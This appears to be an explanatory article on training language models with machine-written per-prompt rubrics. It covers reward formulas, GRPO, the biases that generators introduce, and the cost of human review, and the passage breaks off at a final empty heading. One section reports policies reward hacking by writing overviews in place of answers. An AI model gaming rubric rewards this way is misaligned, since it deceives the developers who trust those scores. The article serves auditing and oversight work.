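# Reviewing machine-written rubrics in reinforcement learning: how they are made, how they go wrong, and what audits can catch

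## What a per-prompt rubric is and how it becomes a reward

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading responses to one prompt. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark essays against such lists. Since 2025, a growing number of developers have used one model to write a separate rubric for every prompt in a training set and another to grade responses against those rubrics, then trained a language model on the grades. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released about 20,000 rubrics for medical questions and about as many for science questions. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated 130,000 checklists, which are rubrics made up of yes/no questions. Each rubric determines what the model being trained gets credit for on its prompt, and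 the effect of an error in a rubric depends on how the rubric becomes a reward.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The program's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. After many attempts, it learns to heat when the room is cold and stop when the room is warm, without being given that rule.

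With language models, the policy is the model, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the whole response. The model usually gets a single reward, for the finished text. Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model already writes fluently, so training mostly changes how likely it is to give each of the responses it could already produce. Developers tend to add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for a flawed reward makes the policy worse at the real task.

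For some tasks, a script can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against its tests. Lambert and others call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the main ingredient in training reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. A script can't score most of what people ask a model. If a parent asks whether a toddler's fever needs a doctor, ten good answers could have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad answer might differ from a good one only by a missing warning.

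### Where a grade can come from when no script can give one

The older solution is a trained reward model. People pick the better of two responses, and developers train a separate model to predict those choices. Its score is the reward. This takes a lot of human labour. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The score also comes with no explanation. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models learn to favour superficial features of the preferred responses, such as length, formatting and the annotators' quirks.

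A fixed list of principles avoids the labelling. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges responses against a short written set of principles that applies to every prompt. One person can read the whole list in a few minutes and object to parts of it. But the same principles have to cover both a tax question and a wedding speech, and Viswanathan and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of criteria can be comprehensive.

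A per-prompt rubric replaces a constitution's short list of principles with detailed criteria for a single prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, fixed before anyone sees the prompt, and a rubric as what that distribution yields once the prompt is known. In practice, most systems don't compute these probabilities and instead ask a model, called the generator, to write one rubric per prompt. The added detail makes oversight harder, because a developer who could once read every principle now has tens of thousands of rubrics to check.

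The medical set from Gunjal and colleagues gives a feel for the material. One prompt describes a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The generator saw the question together with a reference answer, a trusted answer that recommends about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), and produced these criteria, shortened here:

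| Criterion | Category | Generator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the bicarbonate requirement | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
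| Notes that the base deficit shows severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

The average rubric in that set has 7.5 criteria.

### From criteria to one number

A second model, the judge (some papers call it the verifier), checks a response against the criteria one by one. Gunjal and colleagues then combine the verdicts into a weighted average:

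$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. For training, the team replaced the generator's own weights with one weight per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

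The weights in a rubric with one criterion of each kind add up to 2.9. A response that misses only the Important item scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76, and one that misses only the Essential item scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. Under the medical generator's instructions, a response that misses an Essential criterion is "invalid", but the average doesn't enforce that. Lesser items can make up for a missed Essential one, especially in a long rubric. With the category weights, the bicarbonate rubric adds up to 5.3, so a response that omits only the recommended dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81.

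The formula adds a criterion's weight whenever the judge marks the criterion as met, so a pitfall with a weight of +0.9 has to describe something good. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". However, their instructions to the generator ask for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with weights of −1 or −2, and their two sample rubrics are inconsistent. The medical pitfall above describes a failure, while the science pitfall describes a success (the answer must not treat a covalent acid as if it were an ionic compound), yet both carry −1. If both carried +0.9, the science item would work, but the medical item would reward a response for leaving out the warning. The samples don't show how the training code handled such items, so anyone reviewing a set like this should find out which convention the code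 applies before judging any pitfall.

Negative weights can also push the reward above 1. The generator's weights for the bicarbonate rubric sum to 21, but a response that earns all the positive points and avoids the pitfall scores 22, so dividing by the sum gives a reward slightly above 1. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) divides by the sum of the positive weights only, which caps the reward at 1. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, allows no negative weights and lets the judge give partial credit between 0 and 1.

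Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the response together with the whole rubric, including category labels, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The training code rescales this rating to lie between 0 and 1. They call this implicit aggregation and the weighted average explicit aggregation. The implicit version needs fewer judge calls. With 7.5 criteria and the 16 responses per prompt that the team used, it takes 16 overall ratings per prompt instead of about 120 separate verdicts. It also performed better overall. The team found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the practitioner. Explicit aggregation gives an auditor a record of the verdict on each criterion, whereas an overall rating of 6 does not show how much the missing dose counted.

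### Only differences within a group teach anything

Whether a reward of 0.76 should encourage or discourage the policy depends on what else the policy could have written. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. PPO, an earlier standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead gets this baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

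The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The result is the response's advantage. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, within a limit on how far a single update can push. With four responses and the four-item rubric from before, the numbers come out like this:

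| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 1.00 | +1.59 |
| Misses the Important item | 0.76 | +0.05 |
| Misses the Essential item | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Misses the Optional and Pitfall items | 0.59 | −1.04 |

The response that lacks the essential fact gets a higher reward than the one that includes it but makes two smaller mistakes, so the policy learns to avoid the second response more strongly.

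If every response in a group gives the right dose, the dose criterion adds the same amount to every score and the subtraction removes it, so the criterion has no effect on training for this prompt. The same is true of a criterion that every response fails. A badly worded criterion can therefore have no effect while the policy's responses all pass or all fail it, then start to affect training once their results differ.

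The division can also cancel the effect of a criterion's low weight. If half the responses in a group meet every criterion and the other half miss only the Optional one, the rewards are 1.00 and 0.90, but after the division the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. They would be the same if the group had split in half over the Essential criterion instead. A weight only sets a criterion's influence relative to the other criteria on which the same group varies, so giving a doubtful criterion a low weight limits its influence less than it seems to.

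GRPO also gives every token in a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) the same advantage. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* points out that the update doesn't tie credit to the passage that met a given criterion. *Dr.Credit* describes the same problem in research agents, whose answers follow many rounds of searching, some useful and some wasted. If the response with the right dose also opens with a compliment, the update favours both. Over thousands of prompts, chance pairings like this should cancel out, but features that regularly accompany a high score keep getting credit.

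### What the training experiments found

Gunjal and colleagues tested mainly on HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. A judge model checks each response against the physicians' criteria for that conversation, and the score reflects the share of available points that the tested model earns.

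Every conversation comes with a human rubric, so the team could compare training on human rubrics with training on machine-written ones. They set aside 1,000 conversations for testing, trained on about 3,500 of the others, and changed only the source of the training signal between runs. All the rubric runs in this comparison used the overall rating (implicit aggregation).

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
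|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, generator without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Generated rubrics, generator with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The fair comparisons are between methods given the same information. Without reference answers, rubrics raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0%. With them, the gain was about half as large, from 31.7% to 35.9%. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference answer, but the gap between 32.0% and 31.7% is too small to support that. On these figures, a good reference answer raised the score about as much as a rubric that the generator wrote without one.

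The results in the last two rows probably did the most to make the method attractive. The paper describes policies trained on generated rubrics as comparable to those trained on the physicians' rubrics, and the generated rubrics cost a tiny fraction as much. But this result is about averages, so a generated set that trains a policy equally well can still contain hundreds of rubrics that a physician would reject.

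The HealthBench scores call for some caution because HealthBench is itself a rubric test with a model as judge and resembles the training signal more than an independent measure would. In the main comparison, where the policies trained on the 20,000 medical prompts, the same model (GPT-4o-mini) supplied the training rewards and graded the final responses. A habit that this model scored highly would therefore have raised both the rewards and the final scores. GPQA-Diamond gives cleaner evidence because it is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with an answer key. On that test, the policy trained with rubrics scored 7% higher in relative terms than the one trained on plain ratings, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

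The team also varied the rubrics. Training on the full rubric gave 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the Essential criteria alone. Leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score, and leaving out the category labels raised it to 38.8%. The team suspects that models write poor pitfalls because a good one requires anticipating how a response will go wrong. The full rubric's 37.2% and the 35.9% in the table appear to come from the same set-up, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

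A policy trained with the same four criteria for every prompt (correct information, a complete answer, concision and practical help) did worse than policies trained with per-prompt rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic criteria not capturing what each prompt requires. Rubrics also made small judges more usable. In a separate comparison on synthetic (machine-generated) medical data, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

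Viswanathan and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, averaging over 25 scorings. Where a short program could check an item, such as a required keyword, its result counted too. The response with the higher weighted average won. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained on them with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the winner of each pair more likely and the loser less likely. This method uses a fixed collection of pairs, while GRPO has the policy write new responses throughout training, but in both, only differences between responses to the same prompt affect what the policy learns.

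The most informative comparison in that paper keeps the same judge and training procedure but removes the checklist. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response fulfils, the starting model scored 78.1%. Training on checklist scores raised this to 84.1%, while training on the same judge's overall scores lowered it to 76.1%. On IFEval, which tests format rules that a program can check, the corresponding averages were 77.3%, 78.6% and 75.2%. The paper also reports gains of about four points on FollowBench, another test of instruction following, and three points on Arena-Hard, which compares responses to everyday requests with a rival model's. Checklist feedback was the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks. The paper's title still slightly overstates the result, because training with one reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, which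 also compares responses to everyday requests, and a second reward model came within a point of the checklists on InFoBench (83.5%).

Both studies trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. Neither shows whether larger models would gain as much or find other ways to score well.

### How the method spread

Han and colleagues date the use of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026. Before that, rubrics were used mainly to evaluate models and guide alignment. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the approach has since shown promise in science, health care, instruction following and agents that carry out tasks. Shan and Shao also list versions for images and speech, and they find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of commercial models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.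 The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. Shan and Shao warn that developers document these practices only in part, so outsiders cannot tell how many rubrics are used in production or who reviewed them.

Newer methods have started to revise rubrics during training. *EvoRS* (2026) traces a progression from broad principles to per-prompt rubrics, and then to rubrics updated using the policy's own responses, while the procedure for turning criteria into a reward has mostly stayed the same. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* notes, however, that most methods still build their rubrics separately from the policy's training and keep them fixed. A reviewer can examine a fixed set in full before training starts, but cannot see the responses the policy will be writing by the end.

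## How rubrics are generated and where a bias can enter

A generator can write 100,000 rubrics from a few inputs: a page or two of instructions, some reference answers or sample responses, a weighting scheme and perhaps a filter that discards bad rubrics. A mistake in the instructions can affect the whole set rather than a single prompt. The instructions, weights and filters are short enough to read in full. Generation procedures differ mainly in what the generator receives besides the prompt.

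### Writing from the prompt alone

The simplest procedure is to give the generator a prompt and ask for a list of criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the direct method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* and warn that it tends to repeat the prompt in list form. If a user asks for a short, funny poem about cats, the only criteria may be that the poem is short, funny and about cats. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe a related problem they call rubric drift, where the criteria become generic, invented or unrelated to what responses look like.

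Anything in a machine-written rubric that doesn't come from the prompt or the instructions comes from the generator's learned standard for a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on rubrics that six different models wrote without reference answers, and the policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. GPT-4o's rubrics did best, but rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (31.9%) did slightly better than those from a 32-billion-parameter one. The team concludes that more capable models generally write more effective rubrics, but these figures support that only weakly. Because the range is narrow, a developer could also swap the generator without changing the benchmark score much, so a steady score is poor evidence that the rubrics haven't changed.

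### Writing from a reference answer

In their main procedure, Gunjal and colleagues give the generator the question and a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, each from about a page of instructions. The instructions call for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a weight and a one-sentence description that opens with the criterion's category. They describe the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, to be used only as guidance.

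A more detailed reference answer gives the generator more guidance. The reference answer for the bicarbonate question works through the calculation, and almost every criterion traces back to it. In the team's science sample, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is one sentence: "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The generator wrote seven criteria, and only one could have come from that sentence. The others rest on the question and the generator's own knowledge. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the generator copied the word into an Important criterion.

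Reference answers can be wrong too. Gunjal and colleagues describe theirs as coming from experts or stronger language models, and they acknowledge that rubric quality depends on these answers. If a reference answer gives the wrong dose, the rubric can mark that dose as Essential. A single error like this is an isolated defect, but if one model wrote a large share of the reference answers, its habits can spread across the set.

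Some effects of the instructions are easy to measure. The medical set has 20,166 rubrics and 20,215 pitfalls, and the science set has 20,625 rubrics and 21,808 pitfalls, so both average about one pitfall per prompt. The instructions tell the generator to match the number of criteria to the question's complexity, yet the average is only 7.5. Unless many rubrics fall below the minimum of seven, most must have seven or eight criteria whether the question is hard or easy. The instructions don't explain why the generators stayed so close to the minimum, and a reviewer would only find this pattern by counting the criteria.

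### Writing from flawed responses

Viswanathan and colleagues treat a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail. To find such requirements, they had four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each prompt. Given those responses, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways they could fail and gave each an importance weight from 0 to 100. They ran this on 130,000 prompts from WildChat and called the result WildChecklists.

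They also compared the procedure with the direct method, reviewing checklists for 50 instructions by hand and using GPT-4o to review checklists for 500. A natural checklist follows from the instruction, and an atomic one tests one aspect of quality per item.

| | Direct: by hand | Direct: GPT-4o | From responses: by hand | From responses: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 40.6% | 56.0% | 51.2% |
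| Natural | 94.9% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| Objective | 88.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| Comprehensive | 74.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 64.8% |
| Atomic | 68.0% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

The 38% and 56% in the manual review are 19 and 28 checklists out of 50. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in four. GPT-4o's preference is less likely to be chance because it is based on ten times as many instructions. Policies trained on the response-based checklists also did better on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third, which is further evidence for the method.

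The two reviews differ on atomicity and on which method gives more comprehensive checklists, although Viswanathan and colleagues write that the reviews point in the same direction. GPT-4o found almost nothing wrong with the atomicity of the direct checklists, while the manual review scored it at 68%. The reviews covered different sets of instructions, which may explain part of the gap, but 30 points is a lot. It is worth testing a model on rubrics that people have already marked before using it to check for compound criteria.

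The sample responses introduce another bias. The four small models, the generator, the judge and the policy are all from the Qwen2.5 family. A mistake that the small models rarely make will rarely appear in the samples, so the generator is less likely to write a criterion against it.

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its tone suits the context. They cite an earlier team that had met a similar problem and added three fixed instructions to its reward model.

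The fix added the same criterion to 130,000 checklists. That criterion combines two questions, although the team wanted each criterion to test one thing. The judge's instructions for scoring every criterion repeat both demands, so extra material can lower a response's score in two ways. If the judge regards an unrequested safety warning as excessive, that preference will affect rewards throughout the set.

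### Contrasting better and worse responses

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator, GPT-4.1-mini, responses that have already been ranked and has it identify what separates the better from the worse. The generator first extracts the prompt's explicit requirements and labels them hard rules. It then notes specific differences between the responses and turns each one into a general principle.

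This last step is compulsory. Liu and colleagues want principles that apply to any response, so their instructions make any criterion that refers to concrete facts, names or events invalid. A criterion that requires 150 mEq of bicarbonate could not appear. Li and colleagues want criteria tied to the case in hand and tell their generator, "Do not produce generic, reusable criteria." A line or two of instructions therefore decides whether the rubrics in a large dataset can check facts.

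For general conversation, the team took rankings from existing preference datasets. For one set of formatting tasks, it ranked responses by using programs to check which ones followed the rules. For science and medicine, the team had open models answer the questions and two reward models rank the answers.

The filter uses the rankings again. A judge sees a rubric and a pair of responses and picks the better response, and the pair and its rubric stay in the dataset only if the pick matches the ranking. In science and medicine, this checks the rubric against the two reward models, though Liu and colleagues describe it as a check against human preferences. If those models favour long answers, rubrics that reward length will pass more easily. The filter also can't show whether a rubric helped, because a judge that would have picked the higher-ranked response without a rubric will pass even an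 empty one. The team acknowledges that its rubrics may still carry biases from the models and data, especially on subjective or culturally nuanced criteria. It is also unclear which model did the filtering, because the paper's main text describes the same model that wrote the rubrics, while its table of settings lists Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge.

OpenRubrics has no numerical weights. Priorities come from the judge's instructions, which require the judge to identify the most important objective criterion, such as a word limit or a required format, as the gatekeeper. Criteria like "write clearly" can't be gatekeepers. A reviewer who reads only the rubrics would not learn that format rules come first.

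*CDRRM* (2026), a method for training reward models, also writes rubrics by contrasting responses, using the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It takes its data from OpenRubrics, so a systematic error in that dataset's rankings could carry over into its rubrics.

### Merging rubrics and making them harder

Li and colleagues built RubricHub from about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, using a three-stage procedure they call coarse-to-fine generation.

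Each generator first writes criteria from the prompt and a reference response, following a long list of rules. Under one rule, if the reference response adds safety notes or formatting that the user didn't ask for, the generator must write criteria that require them. If the reference responses tend to use headings and bullet points, this rule makes that formatting a requirement.

Another rule calls for cautions, professional referrals or expressions of uncertainty whenever a topic involves medical, legal or financial risk. In the team's medical sample, a patient who has recently had a cast removed asks why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. The first twelve criteria are worth 88 points, of which 44 are for explaining the colour and 28 are for warning signs, telling harmless redness from serious problems, and contacting the surgeon. A clinician may think that split is right, but the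 same rule governed the roughly 30,000 medical rubrics in the set, so someone should decide whether it is right for all of them.

In the second stage, a model merges the rubrics from different generators, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its instructions are to check each criterion for relevance to the prompt and to merge two criteria only if they are identical in meaning. This doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that the result "explicitly eliminates single-source bias", because a relevant criterion that reflects one generator's taste survives, though with a smaller share of the total weight. Merging also doesn't remove a bias that the generators share. When two merged criteria have different weights, the model keeps the higher one, so a warning that one generator weights at 5 and another at 9 ends up at 9. Near-duplicates stay separate. The instructions give "Verify code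 compiles" and "Verify code compiles without warnings" as an example, so code that compiles without warnings earns credit twice.

The last stage makes the rubric harder to satisfy. The team selects two responses that already score highly on the first-stage rubrics and asks a model for stricter criteria that separate them. Because this selection depends on the first-stage rubrics, a bias in those rubrics can affect the new criteria. If the early criteria favour long answers, both responses will probably be long, and the new criteria may describe more things that long answers contain. The initial instructions cap a rubric at 25 criteria, but the finished medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

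Each stage raised the trained policy's scores on two medical benchmarks, so the extra criteria have some value. The team also tried penalties for bad features, but scores fell, which it attributes to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. It dropped the penalties, so every criterion used in training adds points.

RubricHub's rubrics affect the policy before reinforcement learning starts. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six responses to each of a sample of prompts, used the rubrics to pick the best, and trained the policy to imitate about 30,000 of the selected responses. GPT-5.1 was also one of the rubric generators, so any tendency it has can enter the policy through both the criteria and the example responses.

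### Generators that are themselves trained

Liu and colleagues argue that having a commercial model write every rubric can be prohibitively expensive. They used the filtered OpenRubrics data to train a smaller generator, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and a judge of the same size. The trained generator receives only the prompt, but it learned to reproduce rubrics that GPT-4.1-mini wrote with access to ranked responses, so it can imitate rubrics based on comparing responses without being given any to compare.

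The training raised the Qwen model's average accuracy at picking preferred responses from 57.7% to 70.1% when it wrote and applied rubrics. Because the team trained the generator and the judge together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better rubrics.

A trained generator is harder to review than GPT-4.1-mini, for which a person can read the instructions that shaped every rubric. In the trained version, the effects of those instructions, the rankings and the filter are all in the model's parameters, so a reviewer has to go back to the training data. *CDRRM* also starts both its generator and its judge from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The large Qwen3 model supplied both the training rubrics and the verdicts on 3,000 examples for the judge, so the judge may not catch the generator's mistakes if both learned them from that model.

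### Who trains on generated rubrics

The clearest figures on the scale of rubric generation come from company research groups. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, released about 40,000 generated rubrics. Work done partly at Apple produced the 130,000 WildChecklists, and Li Auto's team trained on about 110,000 rubrics. These groups trained policies of 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

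The commercial models on Shan and Shao's list come with no such figures. Li and colleagues count three open models, Baichuan-M2, Rubicon-preview and DR-Tulu, as rubric-based. But a model can train on rubrics that people wrote. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, the project behind Rubicon-preview drew its rubrics from people, language models and collaborations between them. When a developer says it trains on rubrics, it is worth asking who wrote them.

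### The inputs that reach every rubric

The table lists the shared inputs for the four sets with the fullest documentation.

| | Gunjal and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GPT-4.1-mini | Several, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Seen besides the prompt | Reference answer | Responses from four small models | Ranked responses | Reference response, then two high-scoring responses |
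| Weights | Generator picks a category; the team sets four values | Generator picks 0–100; universal criterion gets 100 | None; judge applies a gatekeeper | Generator picks 0–10; merging keeps the higher |
| Filter | None described | Drops non-English, toxic and long conversations | Drops rubrics that don't reproduce the ranking | Drops abnormal lengths and formatting errors |

The four sets also share sources. Gunjal's and Liu's teams both took questions from the same medical reasoning dataset. OpenRubrics and RubricHub both draw on MegaScience, a collection of science questions, and WildChecklists and RubricHub both draw on WildChat. Two rubric sets may therefore have inherited the same skewed selection of prompts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

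Different people control each input. Anyone who can edit the generator's instructions can change every rubric written afterwards, and a well-meant edit can have as much effect as a hostile one. The universal criterion, for example, began as a fix for one observed problem and ended up in all 130,000 checklists.

The developer chooses the generator, but if it runs on another company's servers, that company can update it. If an update happens while a set of rubrics is being generated, the rubrics written before and after it may have different biases, even though the model name is the same.

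Reference answers, sample responses and rankings often come from public datasets that outsiders maintain. An error in one of these datasets, or a deliberate change by someone with access to it, affects only the prompts drawn from that dataset, but those could be most of the prompts in a domain.

Engineers who control the training code can change the weights, filters and judge's instructions without editing any rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' weighted-average version, one number sets the weight of all 42,000 pitfalls, and it differs from the number printed in the rubrics. Filters are harder to inspect because the finished set contains only what passed. To check for deliberate tampering, a reviewer needs the code's change history and a list of who had write access, because the rubrics themselves could look sound.

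### What to read first

A reviewer should start with the generator's instructions, including those for merging and hardening, because they are short and affect the most rubrics. The reviewer can look for rules that apply regardless of the prompt, such as a demand for referrals, a preference for brevity or a ban on specific facts, and ask whether each would be right for every kind of prompt in the set. The instructions reviewed also need to be the version that produced the rubrics, which a dated copy stored with the output would confirm.

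The weights, the filter and the judge's instructions come next, and they can change what a criterion means. Li and colleagues tell their judge that when a criterion gives examples after words like "such as" or "including", a response needn't contain all of them. One criterion in the ankle rubric awards 10 points for listing urgent warning signs "such as" severe pain, rapid swelling, fever and several others. Under the judge's rule, a response can earn all 10 points with only some of these signs, though a reader might assume it needs the full list. A reviewer should also ask for a sample of the rubrics that the filter rejected, since a filter that mostly removes one kind of criterion introduces a bias that nobody wrote into the instructions.

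After that, it helps to find out where the reference answers, sample responses and rankings came from, and which are machine-written. It is worth reading the rubrics only after this step, a few from each source, next to the material the generator saw. A reviewer needs the reference answer to judge whether the 150 mEq taken from it belongs in an Essential criterion, and a physician may need to check that answer too.

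## How long it would take people to read every rubric

Reading 20,000 rubrics takes between 330 and 6,000 hours, depending on how carefully people read, so a developer can have it done if it is willing to pay. The upper figure is a little over three years of full-time work for one person. A set of 130,000 rubrics takes six and a half times as long. It is harder to estimate how much the reading would improve the set.

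### Counting criteria as well as rubrics

Reviewers have to judge each criterion, so the number of prompts understates the work. Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, which would give 20,000 prompts 140,000 to 400,000 criteria. Their medical set, which stays near the minimum per prompt, has about 150,000.

Other generators produce far longer rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) counted 12,956 criteria in RubricHub's rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per rubric. If that average holds for all of RubricHub's roughly 110,000 prompts, the whole set contains nearly three million criteria. Someone who spent a minute on each rubric would have a little over two seconds per criterion.

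### What an expert's time costs

The clearest record of expert time comes from medicine. Canvas Medical, which makes patient-record software, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for grading notes its AI system drafts from recorded appointments. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a rubric for each of the 823 cases for about $14 total, or $0.02 each.

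Reading 20,000 rubrics at the clinicians' rate would take 5,900 hours and cost $590,000, while generating them costs about $400. Reading 130,000 would take about 38,000 hours and cost about $3.8 million, while generating them costs $2,600.

The paper gives the number of validated rubrics as 3,108 in its cost section and 3,060 in its description of the dataset. Using the lower number adds only about 20 seconds to the average time per rubric. The average depends more on which rubrics are counted, since it is 9.5 minutes for all 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created and 33.5 minutes for the 1,646 that ended up in the benchmark.

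These are all high estimates for review, because the clinicians did much more than read. For each case, they studied the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five draft notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote the criteria. The hours also include checking the scores, since the team accepted a rubric only if a judge using it reliably scored the clinician's best note above the worst. Someone reviewing a finished rubric needs to read only the prompt, the reference answer and the criteria. But the clinicians' rubrics were short, with a median of five criteria. For a rubric with 26 criteria, 18 minutes allows about 40 seconds per criterion, which isn't much time to check one that states a dose.

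### Estimating the time for reading alone

Measurements of how long it takes just to read a rubric are hard to find. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for judging fixes to 50 software bugs. One developer edited each draft, and a second developer checked the edits. The researchers didn't time the reviewers, and they list a study of time and mental effort as future work.

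Their drafts give a rough lower limit on reading time. The median draft was about 2,000 characters, or some 330 words, which takes well over a minute to read once at an ordinary pace. That doesn't include time to read the bug report or to think, so a reviewer who spends one minute per rubric is skimming.

Other teams report totals that mix reading with rewriting. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours over two rounds revising model-drafted rubrics, which included scoring code. The rubrics in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on office documents, typically needed two or three rounds of review before they stopped changing, so one pass may not be enough.

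The totals below use one minute for a skim, five minutes for a careful reading and 18 minutes for something close to the clinicians' effort. The five-minute rate is an assumption.

| Set | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 18 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 rubrics (one of Gunjal's sets) | 330 hours | 1,700 hours | 6,000 hours |
| 110,000 rubrics (RubricHub) | 1,800 hours | 9,200 hours | 33,000 hours |
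| 130,000 rubrics (WildChecklists) | 2,200 hours | 10,800 hours | 39,000 hours |

Ten people reading for three hours a day, at five minutes per rubric, would finish 20,000 rubrics in about 11 weeks. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $170,000, which a large AI developer could manage. But the reading has to start again whenever someone changes the generator's instructions, and generating a new set costs only a few hundred dollars. A team can't have people read every rubric if it regenerates them every week or uses a method that rewrites them during training.

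### What reading can fix

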